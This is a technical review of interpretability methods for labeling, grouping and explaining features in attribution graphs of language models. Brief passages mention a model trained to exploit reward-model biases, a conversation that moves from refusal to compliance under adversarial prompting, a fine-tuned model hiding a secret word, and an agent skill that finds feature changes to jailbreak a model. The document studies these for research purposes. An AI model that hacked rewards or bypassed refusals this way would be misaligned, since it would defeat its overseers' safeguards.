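Ameisen and colleagues used scores from language models to compare transcoders of different sizes, but they labeled the features in their graphs by hand. In March 2025, they briefly remarked that human labels were more reliable. They gave no measurements to support this, though they had labeled a great many features.

Kim and colleagues compared their researchers' verdicts with a rule that used only automated scores. The comparison covered 233 features for which one of the paper's authors had decided the correct verdict with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Some of these features were noisy, meaning that their activating texts had nothing coherent in common. The rule accepted 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The researchers caught between 67% and 87% of them, but also rejected more of the sound labels than the rule did. This strictness is useful when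 a wrong label could mislead the rest of an analysis.

Human judgment also varies. The three researchers agreed only moderately to substantially, with kappa values (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48 to 0.66. One of them read a summary of the machine descriptions before looking at the activating texts, and later reversed three verdicts as a result. The other two looked at the texts first and did not have this problem. With only three people, this evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that analysts should form their own view of the texts before reading an automated draft.

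*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of feature-based interpretability, cites earlier advice to treat automated labels only as hypotheses about what a feature represents. The same caution seems sensible for labels written by people.

### A direct comparison of human and machine labels

*ADAG* is the pipeline that comes closest to a fair comparison between a human expert and language models, because both saw the same data. It describes groups of neurons rather than single neurons, with two descriptions per group. The input description covers which prompt tokens drive the group, and the output description covers which next tokens the group promotes or suppresses.

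The test used eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas question. The expert and the explainer each described all eight, and a simulator scored the descriptions by correlation.

| Group | Input: human | Input: model | Output: human | Output: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
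| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| **Mean** | **0.78** | **0.77** | **0.65** | **0.81** |

On inputs, the expert and the model scored almost the same, with means of 0.779 and 0.774. The expert did better on "Texas" and all three "say" groups, and the model did better on the other four. On outputs, the model scored higher on seven groups and tied on "say Austin", with a mean of 0.812 against the expert's 0.648.

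However, the model had an advantage because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group and only the highest-scoring one counted. The paper mentions no such selection for the expert. It also reports that increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 raised the input scores substantially, so a typical single description from the model would have scored lower than those in the table. The expert would probably have outscored a single attempt on inputs, where the means differ by only 0.005. Selection may also explain part of the 0.164 gap on outputs. The comparison would be fairer if the expert could revise against the score, or if the best description were chosen on one set of prompts and scored on another.

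Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the output descriptions and predicted the outputs from them, so it may have done better with its own wording than with a person's. A description can also help a simulator without being much use to a reader. When *ADAG* was run on a larger set of capital-city questions, the winning input description for one group began with the non-word "mustacheardownloader". Claude Opus 4.6 then condensed the group's two descriptions into the readable label "North Carolina". These short labels are not very stable. The same group appears in the paper's appendix as "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in another.

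The test was also small and fairly easy. It used one expert and one well-understood circuit, whose neurons people had already sorted into groups with clear meanings. Ameisen and colleagues preferred human labels for a different task, labeling several hundred unsorted features, so the two findings are compatible. The explainers were small models (a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters for inputs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for outputs), and a stronger model might well write better descriptions.

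The result is good evidence that a language model can draft labels for clean groups about as well as an expert, at least by this measure. It provides little evidence about the features analysts find hardest.

### Several meanings, one prompt

Some features respond to several unrelated things. In a graph explaining why a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that activates on "Michael Jordan" but more strongly on the word "synergy". An automated explainer that reads only the examples with the strongest activations would probably label it "synergy", which would make the feature look irrelevant to the prompt. The analysts kept it with the other Michael Jordan features because they knew which of its meanings applied.

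A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs may represent different things. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on neurons, they had it describe each sign separately and used the description that matched the sign of the neuron's activation on the prompt.

A feature with a single meaning can have several aspects, only one of which matters for a given prompt. In the acronym example from the previous section, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. An accurate general label would mention the word and its usual contexts, but only its first letter, D, matters for completing the acronym. An analyst could not learn this from any set of excerpts, because it depends on the prompt and on the features downstream.

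Automated pipelines differ in how they use the prompt when labeling features. Patel and colleagues instruct the model to rely mainly on the activating texts and to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity. This protects against labels that merely echo the question, but it can produce labels that fit the prompt poorly. For example, one feature in their Dallas graph was labeled "capital (economics)", which matches its activating texts but is the wrong sense of the word for a question about Austin. The pipeline leaves the handling of such features to a later step.

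*ADAG* takes its evidence from the prompts under study, so its descriptions cover the role a group plays in those prompts. A neuron with several meanings can wrongly appear to have only one if the others never come up there. An analyst can combine the two approaches by reading the general excerpts first and then asking what the feature contributes to this particular graph. Patel and colleagues list the lack of such context, including the surrounding features, among the limitations of their pipeline.

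### Arithmetic

Addition is a good test of labels because researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given size. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Following earlier work on neurons by Nikankin and colleagues, they drew an operand plot for each feature active on the equals sign. The plot is a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other, and each point shows how active the feature is on that problem.

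A diagonal line in the plot means the feature responds to a particular sum, since one number rises as the other falls along the line. A regular grid of dots means it responds to the last digits of the two numbers. Within this set of problems, the plot describes the feature completely, so analysts don't have to guess from excerpts what it responds to.

The plots also exposed mistakes. The analysts had used ordinary excerpts to label one feature as responding to sums that end in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The excerpts were misleading because adding such numbers always gives an answer ending in 5. A problem such as 27 + 38 separates the two labels, because its answer ends in 5 but its numbers end in 7 and 8. The difference is obvious on an operand plot. A feature for sums ending in 5 would be active along diagonal lines covering 1,000 of the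 10,000 problems, while the actual feature is active only at scattered dots.

The analysts also had trouble telling apart features that track rough size at different scales. In other cases, they could not tell whether a feature responded to only a few numbers or whether those numbers were simply common in the dataset.

Automated labels based on excerpts do worse still. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems with Gemma-2-2B and had a language model sort the resulting 1,885 group names. About 65% of the names referred to surface tokens, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and 29% amounted to "say a number". Only 12 names, under 1%, described a step in the arithmetic. Earlier work had found that models add by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but hardly any of the names reflected this.

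Yet a language model matched features to their labels 73% of the time on 20 of these graphs, compared with 10% by chance. This score measures whether a label fits the texts, and "plus sign" may fit them perfectly without explaining how the model adds.

Some of the missing structure may have been absent from the graphs, not lost in the labeling. In the examples that Patel and colleagues show, Gemma-2-2B writes its answers one digit at a time, so the graph for 114 + 405 explains only the 5 at the start of 519. The last digits of the two numbers hardly matter for that token.

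Labels seem to improve with better evidence. *ADAG* traced all 10,000 two-digit addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B and produced much more specific labels, such as "sums near 42" for a group involved in 18 + 24. Plots like those of Ameisen and colleagues show that this group is active for sums around 40 but also around 140, which the label omits. Another group in the same circuit is labeled "first operand 86", although 86 appears nowhere in the problem. Changing any one group's activations did not change the model's answer, so the labels have little causal support so far.

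Most behaviors have no equivalent of the operand plot. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if they mislabeled features for a task as orderly as addition, they probably do worse with dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request. Nobody can list every possible request on a grid, so an analyst has to choose which near misses to test. One of the researchers in the study by Kim and colleagues wanted a tool for this that would let users type in new text and see whether the feature activates.

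## Grouping related features

A fully labeled graph can still be hard to read because many of its features have nearly the same label. The hard part of combining them into supernodes is deciding which differences to ignore.

### What analysts go by

Grouping is necessary partly because a transcoder often splits one concept into several narrower features, and a larger transcoder splits it more finely. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, which may explain gaps like the missing word "state" in the previous section. A smaller transcoder would split concepts less but would capture less of the model's computation, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped the related features by hand.

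In the acronym example, the analysts treat the three "digital" features as one unit because only the first letter matters on that prompt and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. If the question were how the model distinguishes "DIGITAL" from "digital", the analysts might have to keep these features separate.

The analysts group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges in the graph, depending on the claim they are making about the mechanism. They also generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. If a group mixed features that promote "Austin" with features that suppress it, their effects would partly cancel, and the group would look less important than its members are.

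The resulting groups can look untidy. In the Michael Jordan graph, one group contains features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features with a second, unrelated meaning, such as the "synergy" feature. They are grouped only because they all help identify the person.

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by the directions they write into the model or by their edges in the graph, but found these methods insufficient. The methods likely fell short because a clustering algorithm applies one measure of similarity to the whole graph, while analysts change measures from one group to the next. The researchers were also dissatisfied with manual grouping, which is slow and probably loses information. It also makes mechanisms hard to compare across prompts, because different members of a family of features may be active on each prompt.

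### Clustering by inputs and outputs

*ADAG* uses clustering too, but compares neurons by what activates them and by what they do to the output. For each neuron in a graph, the software calculates two lists of numbers. The input list shows how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation. The output list shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens. The similarity of neurons i and j is

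S(i, j) = average over prompts of 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the cosine similarity of the two input lists, and b is the cosine similarity of the two output lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The software replaces negative values with zero and averages over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph.

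The expression 2ab / (a + b) is the harmonic mean of a and b, which is high only when both are high. The invented values below show why this matters.

| Pair of neurons | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause, same effect | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same cause, nearly unrelated effects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Same cause, opposite effects | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

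An algorithm called spectral clustering then treats the similarities as a network and divides it where the links are weak. The algorithm requires a preset number of clusters, which the researchers choose by hand. They used 64 for the capital-city questions and 20 for a set of prompts about medication.

Earlier grouping was manual, so there was no accepted definition of a good supernode. *ADAG* proposes three measures. The first is how much the clusters vary in size. The second is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons resemble their own cluster more than the nearest other one. The third is the share of neuron pairs within a cluster that have opposite effects on every candidate output. The table gives results for 64 clusters on the capital-city questions. Normalization discourages the algorithm from producing one huge cluster and many tiny ones.

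| Method | Size variation (lower is better) | Silhouette score (higher is better) | Opposing pairs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalized | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalized | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalized | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, not normalized | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the combined lists | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

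The first method, which *ADAG* adopts, does best on equal cluster sizes and on opposing pairs. Its silhouette score is only 0.19, though, so the clusters are not sharply separated. The score also compares neurons using the same input and output lists as the clustering algorithm, so even a high score would not show that an analyst would find the clusters useful. Equal sizes are also a debatable goal, since a mechanism need not divide into equal parts.

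Switching a cluster off is a better test. Researchers ran the whole pipeline on the capital-city questions, then set the neurons in one cluster at a time to zero while Llama 3.1 8B answered the Dallas question.

| Cluster switched off | Probability of "Austin" | Most likely other answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | – |
| "capital city first token" | Not in the top five | "Texas", 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma", 22.1% |
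| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | "Texas", 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | "Texas", 1.2% |

These effects fit the labels well. Without the first cluster, the model outputs the state instead of its capital, and the same happened on a question about California. Without "Dallas Texas", the model is much less certain which state the question is about. The last cluster suppresses southern capitals, so removing it makes "Austin" slightly more likely.

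The paper lists 21 more clusters for this prompt, and switching off any one of them changed the probability of "Austin" by at most 2.4 percentage points. Some are labeled with other places, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Las Vegas Nevada". The algorithm clusters neurons from all the questions together. This lets researchers follow one cluster across many prompts, but it probably also explains why the Dallas graph contains clusters named after other states.

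### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues used a simpler method and had GPT-5 mini sort its own feature descriptions in three passes. In each pass, the input also included the prompt and the three most likely next tokens.

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and names them. It can leave features ungrouped.
2. It reads the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to an existing group or to none. It may start a new group, but the instructions say this should be rare.
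3. It reviews the result, dropping irrelevant groups, merging equivalent ones and moving misplaced features.

Most of the human judgment is in the instructions, which run to several pages. They require separate groups for features that represent a thing, features that promote the word for it, and features that suppress that word. They call for leaving most grammatical features ungrouped and limit names to five words. They also cover words used in the wrong sense. For example, the feature labeled "capital (economics)" in the Dallas graph would go into a fallback group called "capital (general)", apart from the features for capital cities.

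The researchers compared the pipeline's groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated for a public demonstration of circuit tracing. The prompts include an acronym, currency analogies, small sums and questions about Michael Jordan in three languages. For each group, a language model wrote a description from the labels of its members. The researchers then gave the model two tests like those for single labels. In the feature test, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, and in the text test, the five excerpts out of ten that activated the group's features.

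| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | – | – | 10% | 50% |

Both kinds of group are far more coherent than random ones. The pipeline's lead on the feature test is less impressive than it looks, because the test is based on which descriptions go together, and the pipeline formed its groups from descriptions. People may have grouped some features by their edges, which the test doesn't measure. On the text test, which uses the original excerpts, there is practically no difference between the human and pipeline groups. With Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5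 as the judge, the human groups scored about one point higher on this test than the full pipeline's.

The pipeline's score on the feature test also rises when it groups more features. This may be partly because the test draws its wrong options from ungrouped features. Once the pipeline has grouped every Texas feature, for example, none remain as wrong options to confuse the judge. The human annotators grouped only about 34 features per graph and probably left many closely related features ungrouped.

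The capital-city questions test whether the pipeline produces a group for the state or country that links the city to its capital. It did so on 97 of 100 prompts. When the researchers suppressed a group's activations, the correct answer generally became less likely, and when they doubled them, it became more likely, even on prompts the model had originally got wrong. This is good evidence that the groups contain the right features and don't just have the right name. However, the language model's instructions are to preserve intermediate reasoning steps, with neighboring states mentioned as an example, so they suit this kind of question unusually well.

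On the same 100 questions, the pipeline grouped only 21.6% of raw neurons, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, it found no group for Vermont among the neurons. Many neurons may lack a single clear meaning in their example texts. *ADAG* avoids part of this problem because it compares neurons by what they do on the prompts under study.

### Grouping by rules

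A third design uses a language model only to write test prompts and fixed rules to sort the features. Birardi and Paulo (2026) describe the newest version of this method in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They first presented it in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. The idea is that a feature's behavior on one prompt is ambiguous, but testing it on a few related prompts can often settle what it does.

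For the Dallas question, the language model writes probes such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The software measures each feature on every probe and records where it is most active. The pipeline classifies one feature as promoting the word "capital" because, in one probe, it is far more active on "the", just before "capital city", than on "is" in the original prompt. Based on the original prompt alone, the feature could be a detector for "is", since its activity peaks there.

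The software then applies these rules in order and stops at the first match.

| Order | Role | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector for one word | It peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes |
| 2 | "Say" feature | It peaks almost always on function words such as "is" or "the", and is in layer 7 or later |
| 3 | Relationship | Its activation is spread widely over the text |
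| 4 | Concept | It peaks mostly on content words, or is in one of the earliest layers |
| 5 | Review | None of the above, so the pipeline leaves it out |

Each feature also gets a name, which for most features is the content word on which it is most active. For a "say" feature, the software uses the nearest content word within seven tokens. Features with the same role and name form a group.

On the Dallas prompt, the pipeline sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". A human-annotated graph of the same prompt has just over 20 features in five groups. The pipeline's graph scores 0.83 for completeness and the human one 0.70, but a graph with about twenty times as many features would be expected to score higher.

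Birardi and Paulo therefore also tested whether the groups have the effects their names suggest. For an answer about Ohio, for example, they suppressed the groups for the Ohio city, state and capital, amplified the matching Texas groups, and checked whether the model then output "Austin". Across the 49 states other than Texas, this worked for 40 with the pipeline's groups and 38 with the human-made groups. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of their meaning worked for at most 6 states, and using human-made groups with shuffled names worked for none.

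The human groups did almost as well as the pipeline's while amplifying an average of 4 features at a time, compared with about 97 for the pipeline. An analyst who wants a small diagram might therefore prefer the human groups. However, only the Dallas graph had human annotations, and the suppressed groups always came from the pipeline, so the comparison is not purely between human and machine.

The full experiment covered four kinds of question. For each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and a range of strengths, and counted the best result. The table also shows how often swaps worked with all three groups at one fixed strength.

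| Question | Swaps | Best setting | Fixed setting | Random features, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% |
| Author who created a character | 90 | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The groups clearly capture something that random features do not. (For state capitals, an appendix lists a 4.6% success rate for single random attempts, which is hard to reconcile with 0.7% for the best of several, but both figures are far below the pipeline's.) The gap between the two settings matters more in practice, because someone who amplified all the groups at the default strength would see most swaps fail and would have to search for the combination that works.

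Random features also removed the original answer about as often as the pipeline's groups did, and more often in three of the four sets. Removing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a group has the right name, whereas producing the correct new answer is much less likely to happen by accident.

### What an analyst would have to correct

On the Dallas prompt, the most serious correction to *ADAG*'s clusters would be to separate the Dallas and Texas steps, because an analyst of this prompt most wants to see how the model gets from one to the other. The human analysis has a separate group for each, but none of the 25 clusters that *ADAG* lists for this prompt is named for Texas alone. The similarity measure may be responsible. It traces every neuron back to the prompt tokens, so a Texas neuron that is active because of the word "Dallas" gets much the same input list as a Dallas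 neuron. If both also promote "Austin", little distinguishes them.

Repairing such a cluster is much harder than deleting the clusters about Iowa and Nevada. The analyst can either request more clusters, which redraws all of them, or go through the neurons one by one. The analyst has no single rule to inspect, because each assignment depends on the whole table of similarities.

Patel and colleagues' groups are easier to edit because they have readable names and an analyst can move one feature at a time, but the likely errors are harder to notice. The language model is not given a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges, so it may combine two features that have similar descriptions but act on different parts of the graph. An analyst would have to check each group's edges before drawing an arrow from it. The "capital (general)" group needs the same check, since a feature that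 usually concerns finance may still help the model under study find a capital city.

An analyst would sometimes also have to add features, as in the two capital-city graphs where the pipeline missed the intermediate step. On the addition graphs, the group names were so uninformative that the analyst would have to start almost from scratch, even though the groups passed the feature test 87% of the time.

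Probe prompting gives an analyst the clearest record, since every assignment can be traced to a measured value and a threshold. Many of the analyst's corrections would be to group names. A feature that detects Rhode Island went into a group called "Island", and a group for Huckleberry Finn was called "uckleberry". Some names also misdescribe what the group represents. When the researchers amplified a group named for the company behind the Oculus headset, the model produced "Rift", so the group seems to have represented the product instead.

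The method is also less consistent on some subjects than others. Among features that appeared in the graphs of two different states, it put 7.3% into groups with unrelated meanings. For books the figure was 39.7%, although the researchers suspect their software for matching literary names caused some of this.

The roles assigned to features seem fairly insensitive to the exact thresholds. The paper's limitations section lists this sensitivity as unmeasured, but an appendix reports that moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. Prompts in other languages are a bigger problem because the rules rely on a list of 87 English function words. A French prompt gave incoherent results until the researchers added French function words.

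No one has yet timed analysts correcting all three kinds of output on the same graphs. When a question has an intermediate step that is easy to name, the description-based groups would probably take the least work, because they usually include that step and have readable names. Probe prompting seems better when an analyst must justify each assignment to someone else. *ADAG* is most useful for following the same groups of neurons across many prompts, as long as the steps of interest have different causes or effects.

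### Whether human groups are a fair standard

Human groups are an incomplete standard for judging these systems because they record only what an analyst needed for one explanation. The annotator of the Dallas graph chose just over 20 features because five boxes were enough to show the path to "Austin". Birardi and Paulo's pipeline grouped more than 400 others. We can't tell from the human graph whether those assignments are wrong, because the annotator may have seen the features and not needed them.

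The same problem arises in deciding how finely to group features. On a prompt asking for the season after spring, the human annotator made a general group for seasons and times of year, while the pipeline of Patel and colleagues made a group called "say summer". The broad group is enough to support the claim that the model recognizes a question about seasons, but an analyst needs the narrower one to explain why the model answers "summer" and not "winter". On a prompt about national languages, the pipeline separated countries, nationalities and languages, which the human annotator had combined. A score for agreement with the human version would count both differences as errors.

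The comparisons use only one human annotation per graph, so they also can't show how much two analysts working separately would differ. If two experts often disagreed about a quarter of the features, a pipeline that disagreed with one of them equally often would be doing as well as a person. Researchers could measure this disagreement by asking several analysts to group the features in the same graph, first with no particular claim in mind and then in support of a stated one. If grouping depends on the claim as much as Ameisen and colleagues suggest, the analysts should agree more the second time.

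Stating the claim first would also make the automated systems easier to judge. The capital-city test already starts from the claim that the model uses a particular state or country as an intermediate step, and checks only whether the pipeline produced a group for it. The rest of the graph can be grouped in any way that does not obscure that step. For a behavior nobody has explained, a human grouping is also a hypothesis, and a different grouping from the pipeline may be better.

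## Forming a hypothesis about the mechanism

A grouped graph shows which groups of features promote or suppress which others. A hypothesis also states what each step contributes, specifically enough to predict what would happen if someone changed that step. In the Dallas example, the hypothesis that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step predicts that replacing Texas with another state will change the answer to that state's capital.

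### Reading a graph for a claim

Analysts usually start at the output and work backwards, asking what activated each group. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found two paths to "basketball". One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other starts at the name and promotes basketball while suppressing football. If the paths run in parallel, suppressing one should affect the answer much more than it affects the other path, and experiments confirmed this.

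Tracing back through a long conversation works the same way but may need different features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refuses requests, then complies, and finally writes degenerate text. The features in this study describe whole turns instead of single tokens. The researchers followed the strongest edges by hand from the degenerate text back to a feature for adversarial prompts, and from there to features for AI safety, nuclear weapons and domination in earlier turns. When they repeated this with features computed token by token and then aggregated, they found no feature specific to adversarial prompts, so analysts using that graph would have had no reason to propose adversarial prompting as the middle step.

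A second prompt often helps show what a step does. Lindsey and colleagues built another graph for the Dallas sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same shape, with "California" replacing "Texas" and "say Sacramento" replacing "say Austin", which suggested that the middle step could hold any state. The second graph also gave the analysts the features they needed for a test. When they swapped in the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

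Comparing only the pruned graphs can mislead. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and concluded that the model works out the meaning with features shared between languages. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A program that looked for overlap between the pruned graphs would have missed half of those 20 features.

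Analysts also learn from parts of a graph that don't fit their explanation. The model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, described earlier, had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The obvious hypothesis was that the features representing the biases caused this. The graph contained such a path, but it was weak, and features for ordinary cooking contexts, such as herbs, promoted chocolate more strongly. The analysts concluded that training had also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject was food. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both paths mattered.

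### The rhyming poem

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could produce a rhyming line by improvising until the last word and then choosing one that rhymes and makes sense. Anthropic's researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then built a graph for the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them, and they in turn promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. If the model had been improvising, the graph should have had separate paths for rhyme and meaning that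 met only at the end of the line.

The software placed these features at the newline without using any theory of planning. The analysts had to recognize that the position was important. They had mistakenly expected the model to improvise, which probably helped, because they knew where the features would have been in that case.

An early "rabbit" feature isn't enough to show planning, because the model might represent a likely rhyme without using it until the last word. A plan should also influence the words that lead up to the rhyme. The analysts therefore built a second graph, this time for the word "like" in the middle of the line. It contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". An analyst who didn't already suspect a plan would have had little reason to examine that word.

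Experiments supported the hypothesis. When the analysts suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In the original poem, a similar change had an effect only at the newline token.

Lindsey and colleagues believe they would not have guessed many of their findings in advance, but they are judging in hindsight, since they did not formally record their predictions or run a blinded comparison. They accept that a program can find some details, such as the token or layer where a step happens, by trying every possibility. Such a search would probably have found the newline too, but only if someone had first thought to look for the rhyme word before the end of the line.

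### Adding 36 and 59

In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues relied more on prior knowledge. They already knew from Nikankin and colleagues that models add by combining approximate and exact rules, and they found similar rules among the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

One path in the graph handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the rough size of the sum by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

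The feature for the pair of endings belongs to a type that the analysts call lookup table features, because each one stores an entry from an addition table. They found these features in the graph and then worked out why the model needs something like them. Before its threshold is applied, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, say g(a) for the first and h(b) for the second. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Rearranging the terms gives

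[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be as well. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 = 4 or 2 + 4 = 6. A model therefore can't compute a general "sum is 5" feature from the separate numbers in one step. It needs intermediate features for particular kinds of pair. This argument depends on knowing how the model and the transcoder compute, and reading the example texts would not have produced it.

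An analyst can easily read too much into the result of an intervention. When the analysts suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the rough size of the sum but ended in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. From this result alone, an analyst could have reported that the model uses the remaining digit twice. Under that rule, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of pattern.

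Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the graph for that conversation contained the same kinds of addition features as before. A model's own explanation can be a poor source of hypotheses about its mechanism. Automated systems might have the same problem, since a language model asked to propose a mechanism for addition could easily suggest the school method too.

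### Automated hypotheses

Pipelines such as that of Patel and colleagues produce groups, but someone still has to infer the mechanism from them. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) hands more of this work to language models. Its several agents answer questions about a model in plain language, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" They use tool calls to read the attribution graph, moving through it over several steps.

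On the Dallas graph, an agent of this kind might request the strongest inputs to "Austin", read their labels and follow "Texas". It could then request the inputs to "Texas", find "Dallas" among them and report a two-step path. This is the analyst's backward trace, except that a language model chooses which edge to follow. The model doesn't have to read tens of thousands of edges at once, but a wrong choice early in the trace could keep it from reaching the important part of the graph.

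The system needs no extra training for a new task. Researchers write a "skill" instead, which is a prompt describing the task together with suitable tools, such as one for changing the activation of a feature. Tan and colleagues tested three skills:

| Task | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Spurious features in a probe | Find out whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, relies on something irrelevant |
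| Hidden knowledge | Discover what a model knows after fine-tuning has taught it to keep a word secret |
| Jailbreaking | Find changes to features that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse |

On all three tasks, the system roughly matched or beat task-specific methods that did not use the attribution graph. This is encouraging because the agents were off-the-shelf and used one general approach. But capable agents with good tools might do well without the graph, so it is unclear how much the graph contributed. A useful control would be to give the same agents a graph with its edges shuffled.

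Success on these tasks also doesn't require a correct account of the mechanism. An agent could discover a secret word from one revealing label without learning how the model avoids saying it. In each task, people have already supplied much of the hypothesis. An agent asked whether a prediction depends on spurious features already knows what to suspect. In the poem study, the equivalent question would have been whether the model was improvising. An agent could have correctly answered "no" and still missed the discovery if it didn't report what the model was doing instead.

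Other agents propose and test explanations of single features. In *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, an agent suggests competing hypotheses about a feature, writes prompts to tell them apart, and revises its explanation. A second loop looks for new features by generating sets of prompts and examining which activations lie close together. On Gemma-2 models and on transformers with very few connections, the explanations were better than labels written in a single pass. Considering several hypotheses at once makes an agent less likely to settle on the first plausible one. Haklay and colleagues' agent does much the same for components. But both systems explain one part at a time, and describing a mechanism also requires explaining how the parts work together.

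Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, expects agents to play a larger role. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues for studying a network's own neurons and circuits, without first training a second model to extract features, and for running experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations. Studying neurons directly is practical only if most of them make sense. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

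Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and treats these percentages as rough, since they depend on what counts as one job. One example shows how a tool can limit the explanations it produces. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs as well, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The automated tool missed this because it used only earlier text. Running more experiments with the same tool would have repeated the mistake.

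### When one prompt misleads

A hypothesis based on a single graph may hold for that prompt but not for the model in general. Cammarata describes an influential example that predates attribution graphs. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. The circuit became standard evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into shared neurons. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that could serve as this kind of evidence.

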